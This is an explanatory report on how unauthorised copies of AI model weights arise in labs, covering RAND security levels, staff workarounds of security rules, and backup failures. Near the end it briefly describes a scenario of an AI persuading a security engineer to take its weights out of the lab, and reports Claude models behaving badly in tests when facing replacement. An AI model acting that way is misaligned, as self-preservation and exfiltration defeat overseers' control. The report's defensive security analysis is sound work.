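# Unauthorised copies of AI models and the staff workarounds that defeat security controls

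## AI models as files, and who in a lab can reach them

An unauthorised copy of an AI model is a copy of the model's files that someone holds outside the systems its developer has approved for it. The definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers both a spy's copy and one that an engineer puts on a spare server to finish an experiment on time. The engineer's copy is a workaround, an informal way of getting a task done that bypasses a rule or a technical control. Researchers have studied workarounds in many kinds of workplace, but there is little public information about them at frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI systems).

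### What the files contain

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training sets them automatically. During training, a program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and the final weights determine how the model behaves. They are stored on disk as large tables of numbers, which can be copied like any other file.

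A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during or after training. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and hardware fails, so engineers have the software save checkpoints at intervals. A single project can leave many of them, and a late one may perform nearly as well as the finished model.

Someone who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, names two further requirements. One is the computing power to run the model, and RAND put the cost of this at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). The other is the architecture, which specifies the model's operations and their order. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small and many staff have to know it,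 and adds that a thief might infer it from the weights. Training a model costs far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Most of the developer's safeguards are separate from the model's files. When a customer uses a model through the developer's service, programs on the developer's servers can screen the request, log it and close the account. A copy of the weights includes none of these programs. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, so it is copied with them. But Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that whoever has stolen the weights can remove that training.

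### How big a model is

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a consumer portable drive. An office connection running at a full gigabit per second would transfer it in about two and a quarter hours.

The number of bytes used to store each weight can vary. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights is more precise than at one byte, but its file is two terabytes. Half a byte (four bits) per weight reduces the file to 500 gigabytes and makes the model somewhat worse. Four-bit versions still perform decently, so RAND advises security teams to assume that size when they estimate how much data a thief would have to take. In 2024, RAND described some frontier models as already one terabyte or larger and expected them to grow. A checkpoint meant for resuming an interrupted training run is usually bigger than the weights alone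 because it also stores the training program's working numbers.

RAND counts the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a page of notes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, contrasts weights with a lab's know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are a discrete digital object that a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. This advantage depends on the files staying on those servers and on transfers crossing a monitored network. Copying the weights to a drive plugged directly into a machine that holds them bypasses the network.

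### The five settings

The table lists the five environments in which RAND considered how a developer has to protect its weights. The staff in the last column are inferred from the work done in each environment, though RAND briefly mentions several of the roles.

| Setting | What happens there | Whose work touches the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The weights take shape and the software writes checkpoints | Training engineers; the staff who run the computing cluster and its storage |
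| Research | Researchers fine-tune (train further) or study large finished models | Researchers, and engineers who support their experiments |
| Internal deployment | The organisation uses the model for its own work | Engineers who run the internal service |
| Public service | Customers send requests over the internet, and some fine-tune the model for their own use | Engineers who make the model run efficiently; site reliability engineers, who keep the service up |
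| A customer's premises | A separate organisation runs the model independently | That organisation's administrators; the developer's installation staff |

Sending a request to a model requires no access to its weights, so most of a lab's employees can use its models without being able to copy them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, lists four activities whose systems do need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (studying how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour). Even for these activities, a researcher often does not need permission to read the weights, because they can work through a program that runs the model and returns only results.

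Staff often get access to model weights as part of their job. RAND observed in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give the user full access to the weights, and full read access makes copying trivial. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a habit she expected to decline. She named no lab and gave no count, so her remark is evidence that the practice existed but little evidence of how common it was.

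Some people with access do not work in research. Experts told RAND about "break glass" access, an emergency override that can open everything, including all the relevant encryption keys. Its holders may work in operations or legal. RAND was particularly worried about them because the override bypasses many of the defences that apply to everyone else, and some of these departments lack technical expertise.

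One of the sharpest disagreements among RAND's experts was over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The disagreement is partly about tools, since a lab with good restricted interfaces can let many people work with a model while very few can read the file.

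### Access, copies and insiders

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms, such as permissions, passwords and encryption keys, that determine who may read, change or copy something. Containment keeps an AI system, and whatever that system can affect, inside a bounded environment, such as a test machine with no route to the internet. A lab can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it may tightly restrict access to a model's weights while the running model can reach more of the company's network than anyone intended.

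An approved backup is a copy that the organisation makes, records and protects so that it can restore work after a loss. A researcher's private spare may contain the same bytes and serve the same purpose, but the organisation has no record of it, so it cannot locate the copy, check its protection or delete it. Approval alone does not make a copy safe, and RAND includes poorly secured backups among the weaker copies that an attacker may look for.

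An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. The word usually means employees and contractors, though Thiergart and colleagues also class AI models that act against their developer's intentions as a distinct form of insider threat. Insider risk is the chance that this access leads to harm, whether intended or not.

Suppose a security team finds a checkpoint on a server where it should not be, open to half the company. A malicious insider might have put it there to collect later, for money, out of a grievance or under threat. A careless insider might have chosen the wrong setting without realising it. Or a well-meaning researcher might have knowingly broken the rule because the approved storage was full and the results were due in the morning, planning to delete the copy by Friday.

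An unauthorised copy creates the same exposure whether it was made by a careless employee, a researcher who ran out of storage or a malicious insider. The difference matters to the security team, though. Reminding the careless employee of the rule may be enough. The researcher already knows the rule and will probably break it again the next time the storage fills up. The malicious insider will try to hide the copy, whereas the researcher might well have admitted to it if someone had asked without threatening punishment.

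RAND makes a coarser distinction, between intentional threats and nonmalicious insiders. It attributes "a large portion of insider risk" to the nonmalicious group, citing mistakes and poor security habits, but does not quantify the share. An employee who breaks rules with good intentions belongs in that group by motive, but he acts knowingly, and an adversary can use this to coerce him. RAND describes a recruitment method in which an adversary persuades an employee to do something small and forbidden, such as copying one file, by claiming that it hardly matters. The adversary then reveals how serious it was and threatens to report the employee unless he keeps cooperating.

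### The scale from SL1 to SL5

RAND's study also introduced the scale that people in the field now use to describe how well a lab protects its weights. The study defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a system at that level should withstand, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
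- SL2 can probably stop most professional opportunists, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

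RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The task force behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, adding a W for "weights" to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how, but the older labels remain in common use.

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people and reviewed academic, commercial, official and press sources. Fourteen interviewees were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six people from national security agencies, six from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND first sorted attackers into five classes of capability, then compiled 38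 methods of getting at a model's weights and looked for real cases of each. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against. Eight of the methods, for example, scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a lab that aims only at SL3 does not need to defend against them.

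The ratings are rough averages of expert opinion, which RAND adjusted where documented attacks contradicted an expert. Nobody has tested the levels by counting break-ins at labs that meet them. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on the upper levels ranged widely. Some thought SL3's measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort, though only two of them specialised in insider threats.

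The boundary between SL2 and SL3 therefore matters most for unauthorised copies. RAND warns that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to address them. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. This was her informal impression, and it is now well over a year old. If she was right, most frontier labs were then at a security level that was not designed to protect against their own staff.

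Even SL3 is designed to stop hostile people. RAND's example of an insider at this level is the disgruntled employee, whom it groups with criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and industrial spies. The scale ranks attackers by capability, so it has no level for the researcher with the full disk, who is not an attacker. RAND's analysis covers him indirectly, through the wrong setting or forgotten copy that somebody else later finds.

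## Why well-meaning staff work around security rules

A researcher with a full disk may know the rule against private copies and break it anyway. Researchers who interviewed employees at ordinary companies concluded that most of them cared about security but broke rules that got in the way of their work. These interviews only suggest how people in an AI lab might behave. Security departments have often blamed such behaviour on ignorance or defiance instead, and responded with more training or sterner warnings.

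### From awkward interfaces to impossible rules

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) ends its list of principles for designing secure systems with psychological acceptability. Under this principle, protections should be easy enough to use that people apply them correctly out of habit. They should also match the user's own picture of what needs protecting. Someone who thinks "only my team should see this folder" will sometimes make mistakes if they have to express that as a row of numerical permission codes. *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, a later guide for programmers, quotes both parts of the principle.

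Some well-meaning staff break security rules because they cannot follow them. Adams and Sasse studied this problem in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). According to Kirlappos's doctoral thesis at University College London, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2016), Adams and Sasse found that employees had to log in to many systems, each with a long password that they had to change often. Nobody could remember so many changing passwords, so even willing employees could not fully comply. Adams and Sasse objected to security experts' habit of blaming this on lazy users.

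Sasse also supervised Kirlappos's thesis and co-wrote several of the later studies. Much of the evidence for this view therefore comes from one research group.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed a general explanation in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' reasons were mainly the drawbacks and benefits of complying, including those they had already experienced and those they expected.

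In this account, every rule takes some of the employee's time or effort. The burden adds up across rules, so a small new demand may be too much for someone who already follows twenty others. The limit on how much each person will put up with is called the compliance budget. People mostly follow the policy until they reach that limit. Compliance then falls, and it can fall even for rules that take little effort, because by then the employee resents security as a whole.

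A tight deadline lowers the limit. Kirlappos gives the example of an employee who needs information urgently and uses a personal machine to get round the company's website filter. Employers can also influence the limit. Beautement and colleagues advised them to treat employees' patience as a scarce resource and use it where compliance matters most.

Kirlappos describes a classification by Weirich (2005) in which the burdens of following security rules include not only time but also lost access, lost trust and damage to a person's image. An employee loses access when, for example, a rule stops her working from home. She loses a colleague's trust when she refuses to lend him her password, and she may also look paranoid or unhelpful. Refusing takes only a second, but it may do her more harm than anything else a security policy requires of her that week.

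Suppose an engineer has to move a large file between two networks every week. The approved transfer takes two days because someone has to review each request, while copying the file to a portable drive and carrying it across takes ten minutes. She will accept ten working days of delay a year for the sake of security, and other rules already use up four. Three approved transfers use up the remaining six days of that budget, so in the fourth week she uses the drive.

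Suppose an employee needs to transfer data once a week, which takes two days by the approved route and ten minutes with a drive. She follows the rule for three weeks and uses the drive in the fourth, though neither the rule nor her opinion of the risk has changed. A security officer who checked on her during the first three weeks would have found her following the rule. Over a working year of 48 weeks, the approved route would delay her by 96 days, against eight hours for the drive. If she needed the transfer only once a year, the rule would delay her by two days and she would probably follow it. The total delay a rule causes therefore depends on how often people have to follow it, which the people who wrote it may not know.

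Seventeen interviews can show how people reason about rules, but not how large anyone's budget for compliance is. Unless someone measures that limit in advance, the theory can explain any outcome, because one can say that an employee who complied had some budget left and that an employee who did not had used it up. The theory is more useful for identifying where trouble will arise than for predicting what a particular person will do.

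### Shadow security in one multinational

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational. The interviewees worked in Britain and the United States, in departments including customer service, finance and IT, and none ranked above middle management. All 118 understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many also described breaking the company's security rules.

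The paper distinguishes three reasons for this: some employees did not know the rule, some found it too burdensome, and some could not follow it at all. One interviewee was required to move files on an encrypted memory stick but did not have one, so they used an ordinary stick and deleted the copy afterwards. Kirlappos and colleagues call this shadow security, meaning protective measures that staff devise for themselves when they think they cannot follow the official ones. Deleting the copy gave less protection than it appeared to, because a deleted file's data usually stays on the stick until something overwrites it.

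The table shows four of the obstacles that interviewees described and how many of them reported each response. One person could report several.

| Obstacle | What staff did instead | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the remote connection to the company network | Kept working copies of files on their own machines | 12 |
| Long waits for access to a system | Logged in with a colleague's account | 13 |
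| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down and took some care to protect the note | 37 |
| Security controls that blocked the task itself | Found an unapproved method, such as renaming a file so that it passed the email filter | 43 |

These employees were trying to do routine work. One of them described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems he needed, and got it when he was about to leave. Until then he used other people's logins. Another employee carried two company laptops because restrictions on the everyday one made part of the job impossible.

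Copying files to laptops is the closest parallel to an AI lab's problem with unauthorised model copies. An interviewee said the network was slow and some files were large, so the team copied them to their laptops, worked on them there and transferred them back at the end of the day. The team wanted to work faster, and a researcher may want a local copy of a checkpoint for the same reason.

The security department rarely saw any of this, but line managers often did. Managers decided what each member of their team could access, and 57 interviewees said they learned about security mainly by talking to their manager or colleagues. Yet the three managers in the sample had received no security training, and one said the practices they prescribed were based on personal judgement. Managers also had targets to meet. According to Kirlappos and colleagues, they allowed workarounds because these kept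 the work moving.

Employees who reported problems to management seldom saw results. Eight interviewees said the company had ignored their concerns. One had complained about memory sticks, and about a contractor who received a laptop with a director's files still on it. The company also had no routine for checking how a new control affected people's work, so it could mistake a lack of complaints for success. Even with active monitoring, a real attack would have been hard to detect, because when many people break rules for harmless reasons, their activity hides the signs of an attack.

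The sample has limits, since participants answered an invitation in a company newsletter and received about $40 each. The interviewers asked about security policies in general and did not press for confessions. The counts therefore include only people who mentioned a practice, and others may have done it too.

*"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015), by the same group, reports further practices of this kind from interviews at a different organisation. Kirlappos's thesis covers two companies, with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses. An earlier paper, *Comply or Die Is Dead*, describes 126 employees' reasons for breaking policy and also points to the conflict between policy and productive work. It probably draws on many of the same interviews as the 2014 study, so it adds little independent support.

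### Unapproved tools and remote work

*Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, is a study of shadow IT, which is any hardware, software or service that staff use for work without their employer's approval. The researchers surveyed 450 employees at the Dutch branch of a large professional services firm and interviewed 32. Most respondents had university degrees and many handled clients' confidential data, so they are somewhat closer to an AI lab's staff than a general sample of office workers would be.

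Unapproved tools were common at every rank and in every department, so a firm that watched only its junior staff would have missed much of the activity. On client projects, nearly two-thirds of respondents used applications they had installed themselves. About a quarter used private devices or personal email for work. The few differences between groups were mostly unsurprising. Senior managers, for instance, used more outside conferencing tools than juniors did. Use of private devices and home-made software did not differ significantly between ranks or departments.

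The idea of a compliance budget fits some of the interviewees' answers better than others. Ten of the 32 said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked, and five described working around an obstacle to finish a task, both of which fit well. But eight mentioned habit, and 17 did not know the relevant policy, so they can hardly have weighed the effort of following it. The firm had its own well-supported cloud storage service, yet employees also used Dropbox, Google Drive and WeTransfer for work. Van Acken and colleagues suggest that people carried these services over from private life.

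Knowing the danger did not reliably change behaviour. Twenty-three interviewees connected shadow IT with data leaks, and some of them used it anyway. Staff could ask for approval of a new tool through the firm's online service desk, but few did. One employee did not know who the IT department was and expected a negotiation that he or she might lose. Asking was also risky, because a refusal would leave the employee without the tool and with no excuse for using it.

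Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024), in *Beyond the Office Walls*, interviewed 11 fully remote and nine hybrid workers. They found that behaviour depended on how well an employer's rules and tools fitted the worker's own ideas about security. One participant followed the rule to use only company hardware because the company's machine did everything the job required.

Behaviour varied more when the fit was partial. Some people complied half-heartedly, for example by using the same password for a work laptop and for the password manager that held all their other passwords. Some took precautions that no policy required, such as shredding documents at home. One employee used Dropbox despite a ban on outside file-sharing services, because they judged it secure and more practical than the company's own service.

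Where the fit was poor, participants described breaking rules outright for convenience or speed. Some shared work documents over WhatsApp, or sent files to personal email accounts to print them. Others described replacing a work computer's hard drive and creating hidden routes into internal systems. These breaches were not shadow security, because the people involved had stopped trying to meet the rule's purpose, even though they may have meant well towards their employer.

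Distance from colleagues also mattered. One participant pointed out that people in an office can easily ask someone for help, whereas a person alone at home may attempt a workaround they would not have tried at work. Alromaih and colleagues recruited a small, relatively young sample through social media and referrals, so their study can identify kinds of behaviour but cannot estimate how common they are.

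### The case for detection and punishment

According to deterrence theory, people follow rules when they expect to be caught and punished for breaking them, and the certainty of being caught may matter more than the severity of the punishment. If the theory is right, workarounds are common mainly because employers overlook them.

There is some evidence that people comply more when detection is likely. Kirlappos, who is critical of sanctions, cites a 2009 study by Herath and Rao as showing a small improvement in compliance when the probability of detection is high. Some of the remote workers said weak monitoring was one reason people use workarounds. At the multinational, one employee soon learned to lock the screen because a teammate swapped the mouse buttons and turned the display upside down on any computer left unlocked. The penalty was trivial, but it was immediate and almost certain.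 Locking a screen also takes no effort, so the compliance budget explains the result equally well.

The usual objections to sanctions are practical. In the multinational, 43 of 118 interviewees admitted to working around controls that blocked their tasks. A company that disciplined everyone in that position would lose much of its workforce's goodwill, and monitoring software raises so many false alarms that punishment would be uneven. Kirlappos adds that employees who comply out of fear may not understand the risk, and so cope badly when the threat changes. These are good reasons to doubt mass punishment in an ordinary office, but they do not show that guaranteed detection would fail. An AI lab that keeps its weights on a few servers might be able to monitor those closely, even if it could never check every memory stick in the building.

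Surveillance can also backfire. A software developer in the remote-work study avoided the company's encrypted network connection partly because they believed the employer used it to monitor staff. In the Dutch firm, six interviewees trusted the company's defences to protect them. Some expected a warning if they installed anything dangerous and took its absence as a sign of safety, so their belief in monitoring made them less careful.

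The invented engineer shows how the two explanations fit into one calculation. Suppose the trouble and lost standing from being caught would be as bad for her as losing 20 working days. Each trip with the drive saves her about two days. If she considered only her own interests, she would keep using it unless the company caught more than about one trip in ten. If the approved transfer took an hour, the drive would save her only 50 minutes, and catching about one trip in 200 would be enough to stop her. Real employees don't calculate like this, and the figures are arbitrary, but the example shows why a time-consuming rule needs far better detection than a quick one to achieve the same compliance.

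It remains unsettled whether the effort a rule demands or the chance of detection matters more in practice. To find out, an employer would have to vary each separately and record what people did. The interview studies did neither, and they looked mainly at workplaces with burdensome rules and loose enforcement, where both theories predict plenty of workarounds.

### What interviews and self-reports leave out

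Nobody knows how often a workaround leads to a loss. Calculating a rate would require counting the workarounds over some period and the leaks that resulted, and these studies counted neither. For example, twelve people in the multinational kept local copies of files, but nobody counted the copies, traced where they went or checked whether an outsider ever opened one. Beautement and colleagues started from the claim that a significant number of breaches result from employees' failure to comply, but their interviews did not test it.

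Self-reports are also an uncertain guide to what people do. Employees may hide a breach for fear of punishment, and one interviewee at the Dutch firm said they now understood why the conversation was anonymous. Others may forget a shortcut that has become routine. The reasons employees give can be unreliable too, since it is more comfortable to say "the system was too slow" than "I couldn't be bothered". Alromaih and colleagues reduced the pressure on participants by asking why someone might use a workaround, but this made the answers partly guesses about other people. The study also did not compare participants' beliefs about their employers' policies with the policies themselves.

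The security department's view is largely missing from this research. Van Acken and colleagues could not recruit anyone from the IT department to interview, and the multinational study relied on what employees said about the rules. Employees know exactly how much a two-day review delays their work, but they seldom know how many leaks it has prevented. Their accounts can therefore show that a rule is a burden, but not whether it is worth keeping.

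## How unauthorised copies of a model come to exist

Ordinary work in an AI lab produces many copies of a model, and any of them can become unauthorised. Sometimes a person decides to keep one, for reasons much like those office workers gave in interviews. At other times, software makes the copy and nobody notices.

### One checkpoint's path through a lab

Labs publish little about how they move checkpoints, so the path described here follows common practice in machine learning. The figures are for a hypothetical two-terabyte model with one trillion weights.

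Training produces the first copies. A checkpoint saved so that a run can resume commonly holds a high-precision value for each weight and two running averages that guide the weight's next adjustment. Each of these numbers takes four bytes, so one checkpoint of this model occupies 12 terabytes. Saving one every six hours for 60 days would produce 240 checkpoints, or 2,880 terabytes. Few labs would want to pay for all that storage, so an automatic clean-up deletes most of the checkpoints. A researcher who wants to study what the model could do in its third week of training has to copy a checkpoint from that week before the clean-up deletes it. If she puts the copy in her team's scratch space, which is meant for temporary files, the lab's register will list the checkpoint as deleted while a copy still exists.

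The finished model then passes through several more hands.

| Stage | What the work produces | How a copy can leave the official record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A two-terabyte copy in the format that the testing software needs | Testers keep it in case they have to repeat a test |
| Compression | A four-bit version of about 500 gigabytes, which is cheaper to run | An engineer tries several settings and registers only the best result |
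| Fine-tuning | A full two-terabyte variant, or a small file of changes to apply to the original | Failed experiments stay in personal folders |
| Public service | Copies on many servers, which may also keep the file on a local disk so that they restart quickly | A server goes to another team, or to a scrap dealer, with its disk unwiped |
| Work with a partner | A copy on another organisation's machines | The partner's own backups and temporary files multiply it out of the developer's sight |

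Compression and fine-tuning make stray copies harder to find. A security team can look for a file by its hash, a short number calculated from its contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a different one. A search for the original's hash will therefore miss a compressed four-bit version or a fine-tuned variant, even though the variant keeps most of what the original learned in training. A small file containing only the fine-tuning changes is less of a worry because it is of little use without the original weights.

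A developer that shares a model with a partner relies on the partner's records to know what copies exist. A contract can require the partner to list its copies and delete them when the work ends, but the developer has to trust that the partner has complied or pay for an audit.

### Copies that nobody decided to make

Many storage systems take snapshots, automatic records of a disk's contents at set times, so that staff can recover a file they deleted by mistake. Deleting a file does not remove it from earlier snapshots. The researcher with the full disk may delete his private checkpoint by Friday, as he planned, and still leave it in every snapshot taken during the week. If the system keeps snapshots for 30 days, the checkpoint survives for another month. Backup software can also create a stray copy when it backs up an entire laptop that holds a model. That copy is then stored in an approved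 backup system, whose administrators have no reason to know it is there.

File-synchronising programs such as Dropbox copy everything saved in a chosen folder to the provider's servers, and often to the user's other devices. A researcher who saves a model in that folder starts an upload without meaning to. A fast office connection could upload a 500-gigabyte model in a little over an hour, though many accounts would run out of space first. A smaller model would upload faster and be more likely to fit.

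Crashes can also leave copies behind. When a program fails, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to a file, called a core dump, so that engineers can find the fault. If the program was loading or running a model, the dump may include weights. It will seldom include all of them, because a large model is split across several processors or machines, and an ordinary dump leaves out the separate memory on graphics processors, where the weights are usually held. Some crash-reporting tools upload the dump automatically, possibly to an outside company.

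Engineers can also copy a model by accident when they package a program and everything it needs to run into a single file, called an image. If they forget that the folder they are packaging contains the model's weights, every machine that downloads the image also receives a copy of them.

These are all normal features of widely used software. How often they have copied a frontier model is unknown, and a lab might not know how often this has happened on its own systems.

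To find unauthorised copies, a security team first needs to know what storage the organisation has. *퇴사자가 하드 뜯어가도 몰랐다… 우주·항공 기술 유출될 판* (Lee, 2026), a newspaper report on a South Korean audit, describes six state research institutes whose records of hard drives were so poor that nobody could confirm how many there were or which had left the premises. At five of them, people detached 690 drives from PCs in the year to September 2025. Former employees had used 39 of those drives, and 12 of the 39 were missing or outside the institutes. Two of the 12 had belonged to someone who left the Korea Aerospace Research Institute for a university post, and those two drives still held 60,956 files from four security-restricted projects. The institutes were not AI labs, but hard drives like these can also hold model checkpoints.

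### Fear of losing the work

Some people keep a private copy because they fear the official one will be lost. Losses at a government data centre and a film studio show that this fear can be reasonable.

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out in Daejeon at the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. It destroyed G-Drive, a central store for officials' working files. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported that 858 terabytes were lost and that G-Drive had 125,000 actual users. An interior ministry official explained that G-Drive was large, low-performance storage and, unlike other systems, had no backup. According to PC Gamer, the ministry had apparently told staff before the fire to keep everything on G-Drive and not on their office PCs. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly did so and lost a large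 amount of data.

It later emerged that some of the work had survived. Final reports were probably safe in a separate approvals system, and Segye Ilbo's *‘국정자원 화재 유실자료’ 되살린 공무원들* describes how two personnel ministry officials wrote software that recovered five million of their ministry's files. But G-Drive was not the only system without a usable backup. Kim reported in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* that, according to state auditors, the centre had put 237 of its 690 backup facilities in the same server room as the originals, and the fire destroyed both for some systems. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster-recovery system. Services took 95 days to return fully to normal, and the auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs.

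Telling staff to keep files on one central drive helps secrecy because it leaves fewer copies on desks and in bags. In Daejeon it also meant that a fire in one room could destroy years of work. Secrecy may also have made the fire more likely. An official turned away fire inspectors five months before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Kim dates the refusal to 2024 and adds that the room where the fire started was among those the inspectors could not enter. Yet the centre admitted unlicensed subcontractors without checking their credentials, and the auditors blamed the fire on their battery work.

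Daejeon shows why someone might want a private copy, but these accounts do not describe any official keeping one against instructions. The government has responded by planning more official copies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports a plan to duplicate 121 of the Daejeon systems in real time at another centre by mid-2027.

A copy at an employee's home did help Pixar recover *Toy Story 2*. Probably in 1998, someone at the film studio was in the film's main folder and ran a command that deletes everything below the current folder. About 90% of the film's data disappeared, and the backup system had also failed. The Next Web's *How Pixar’s Toy Story 2 was deleted twice* (2012), based on an interview with the technical director Oren Jacob, explains that the backup had reached a four-gigabyte limit and that the error log was on the same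 full volume, so the log recorded nothing. The team restored what it could and worked on the result for a week before realising that it was incomplete. Galyn Susman, the supervising technical director, then remembered the copy on a computer at her house, which was about two weeks old.

This copy helped less than popular versions of the story suggest. Jacob recalled in *How Toy Story 2 Was Deleted* that the team compared it with a two-month-old backup and leftover files from machines around the studio. They accepted roughly 70,000 files and spent a weekend checking another 30,000 by eye. He thought Susman's copy was the best of the three sources, but none was complete. Months later Pixar remade the film almost from the beginning, so little of the rescued animation reached cinemas.

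Susman's copy was probably permitted. The Next Web reports that staff connected her workstation to Pixar's network to load the whole film onto it, and that she then received updates over her home internet connection. Fatherly, a weaker source, reports that the company had given her the computer. Pixar's president, Ed Catmull, wrote that she set up the weekly automatic copying herself so that she could work from home after having a baby. His account, reproduced in Walker's *Deleting Toy Story 2* (2015), mentions no broken rule. Techdirt's *How Toy Story 2 Almost Got Deleted* (2012) includes speculation about whether the copy was against company policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ed Catmull’s ‘Creativity, Inc.’ is a thoughtful look at Pixar* (2014), Catmull took the episode as proof that staff should be free to work in their own way. None of these accounts mentions written permission,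 so it is unclear how formal the arrangement was.

Even so, Susman's copy was not an approved backup. Pixar's technical leaders had been discussing the crisis for 45 minutes or more before she remembered it. The copy was valuable because it was in another building and did not depend on the broken backup system, and an official copy like that would have served just as well. The case therefore supports separate, tested backups much more than it supports secret copies. It also shows a risk of easy access. Around 400 people needed broad access to the project to do their jobs, and Jacob said the deletion could have come from almost any terminal.

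To calculate how much each extra copy of a checkpoint helps, suppose that every copy has a 2% chance of being destroyed in a year and a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others.

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 2.97% |

The second copy removes nearly all the risk of loss. A third barely reduces that risk further, but increases the risk of a leak by about as much as the second did. The percentages are invented, and a researcher's private copy is probably more likely to leak than an official one. The calculation also fails if one event can destroy several copies, as the Daejeon fire did. A private spare is therefore much use only when the official backups are missing, broken or all in one place. Researchers may be unable to check this, and even Pixar's own administrators did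 not know that their backups had stopped working.

### Convenience

Susman made her copy to work from home, not to guard against loss. A researcher may similarly want a local copy of a model because it loads faster. Suppose a compressed model of 500 gigabytes takes 500 seconds to load from busy shared storage and 50 seconds from fast drives in her own machine. If she reloads it 20 times a day while looking for a fault, the local copy saves her two and a half hours a day. A rule against local copies would use up her compliance budget within days.

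The best-known claim that people in AI labs took such shortcuts comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. It met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs for a study in coordination with the State Department. In June 2024, the firm told The Washington Times (2024) that it had learned of individuals running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, also described staff taking their laptops to work at the nearest Starbucks.

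The evidence for this is weak. To protect its informants, Gladstone did not name them or say which labs they were describing. The newspaper report does not give the number of experiments or make clear what was on the laptops. A person in a café may be controlling a model on a distant server, or testing a small model that the lab does not need to protect. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the US government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. Thiergart's 2025 remark about weights on laptops supports the claim but is just as unspecific. Together, the two claims make it plausible that some staff worked this way in 2024 and 2025, but they don't establish how many did or whether anyone still does.

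### Attachment to a model

Developers regularly retire old models because keeping each one in service costs money and uses computing power, and some people are unhappy when they do. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and called it "beloved by many users" inside and outside the company in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Staff can therefore become fond of a model, and some of them may be able to copy it. This isn't evidence that anyone has copied weights to save a model from retirement, and no such case appears to be public.

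The model might also encourage the copying. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) includes a constructed scenario in which an AI system persuades a lab's lead security engineer to take weights out of the lab. An engineer who already wanted to preserve the model would presumably need less persuading.

An official promise to keep the weights ought to weaken this motive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including the loss to users who value a particular model and to researchers who want to study it later. Another reason was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement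 and had no other way to object. Anthropic hoped that preserving their weights would make retirement less concerning to them.

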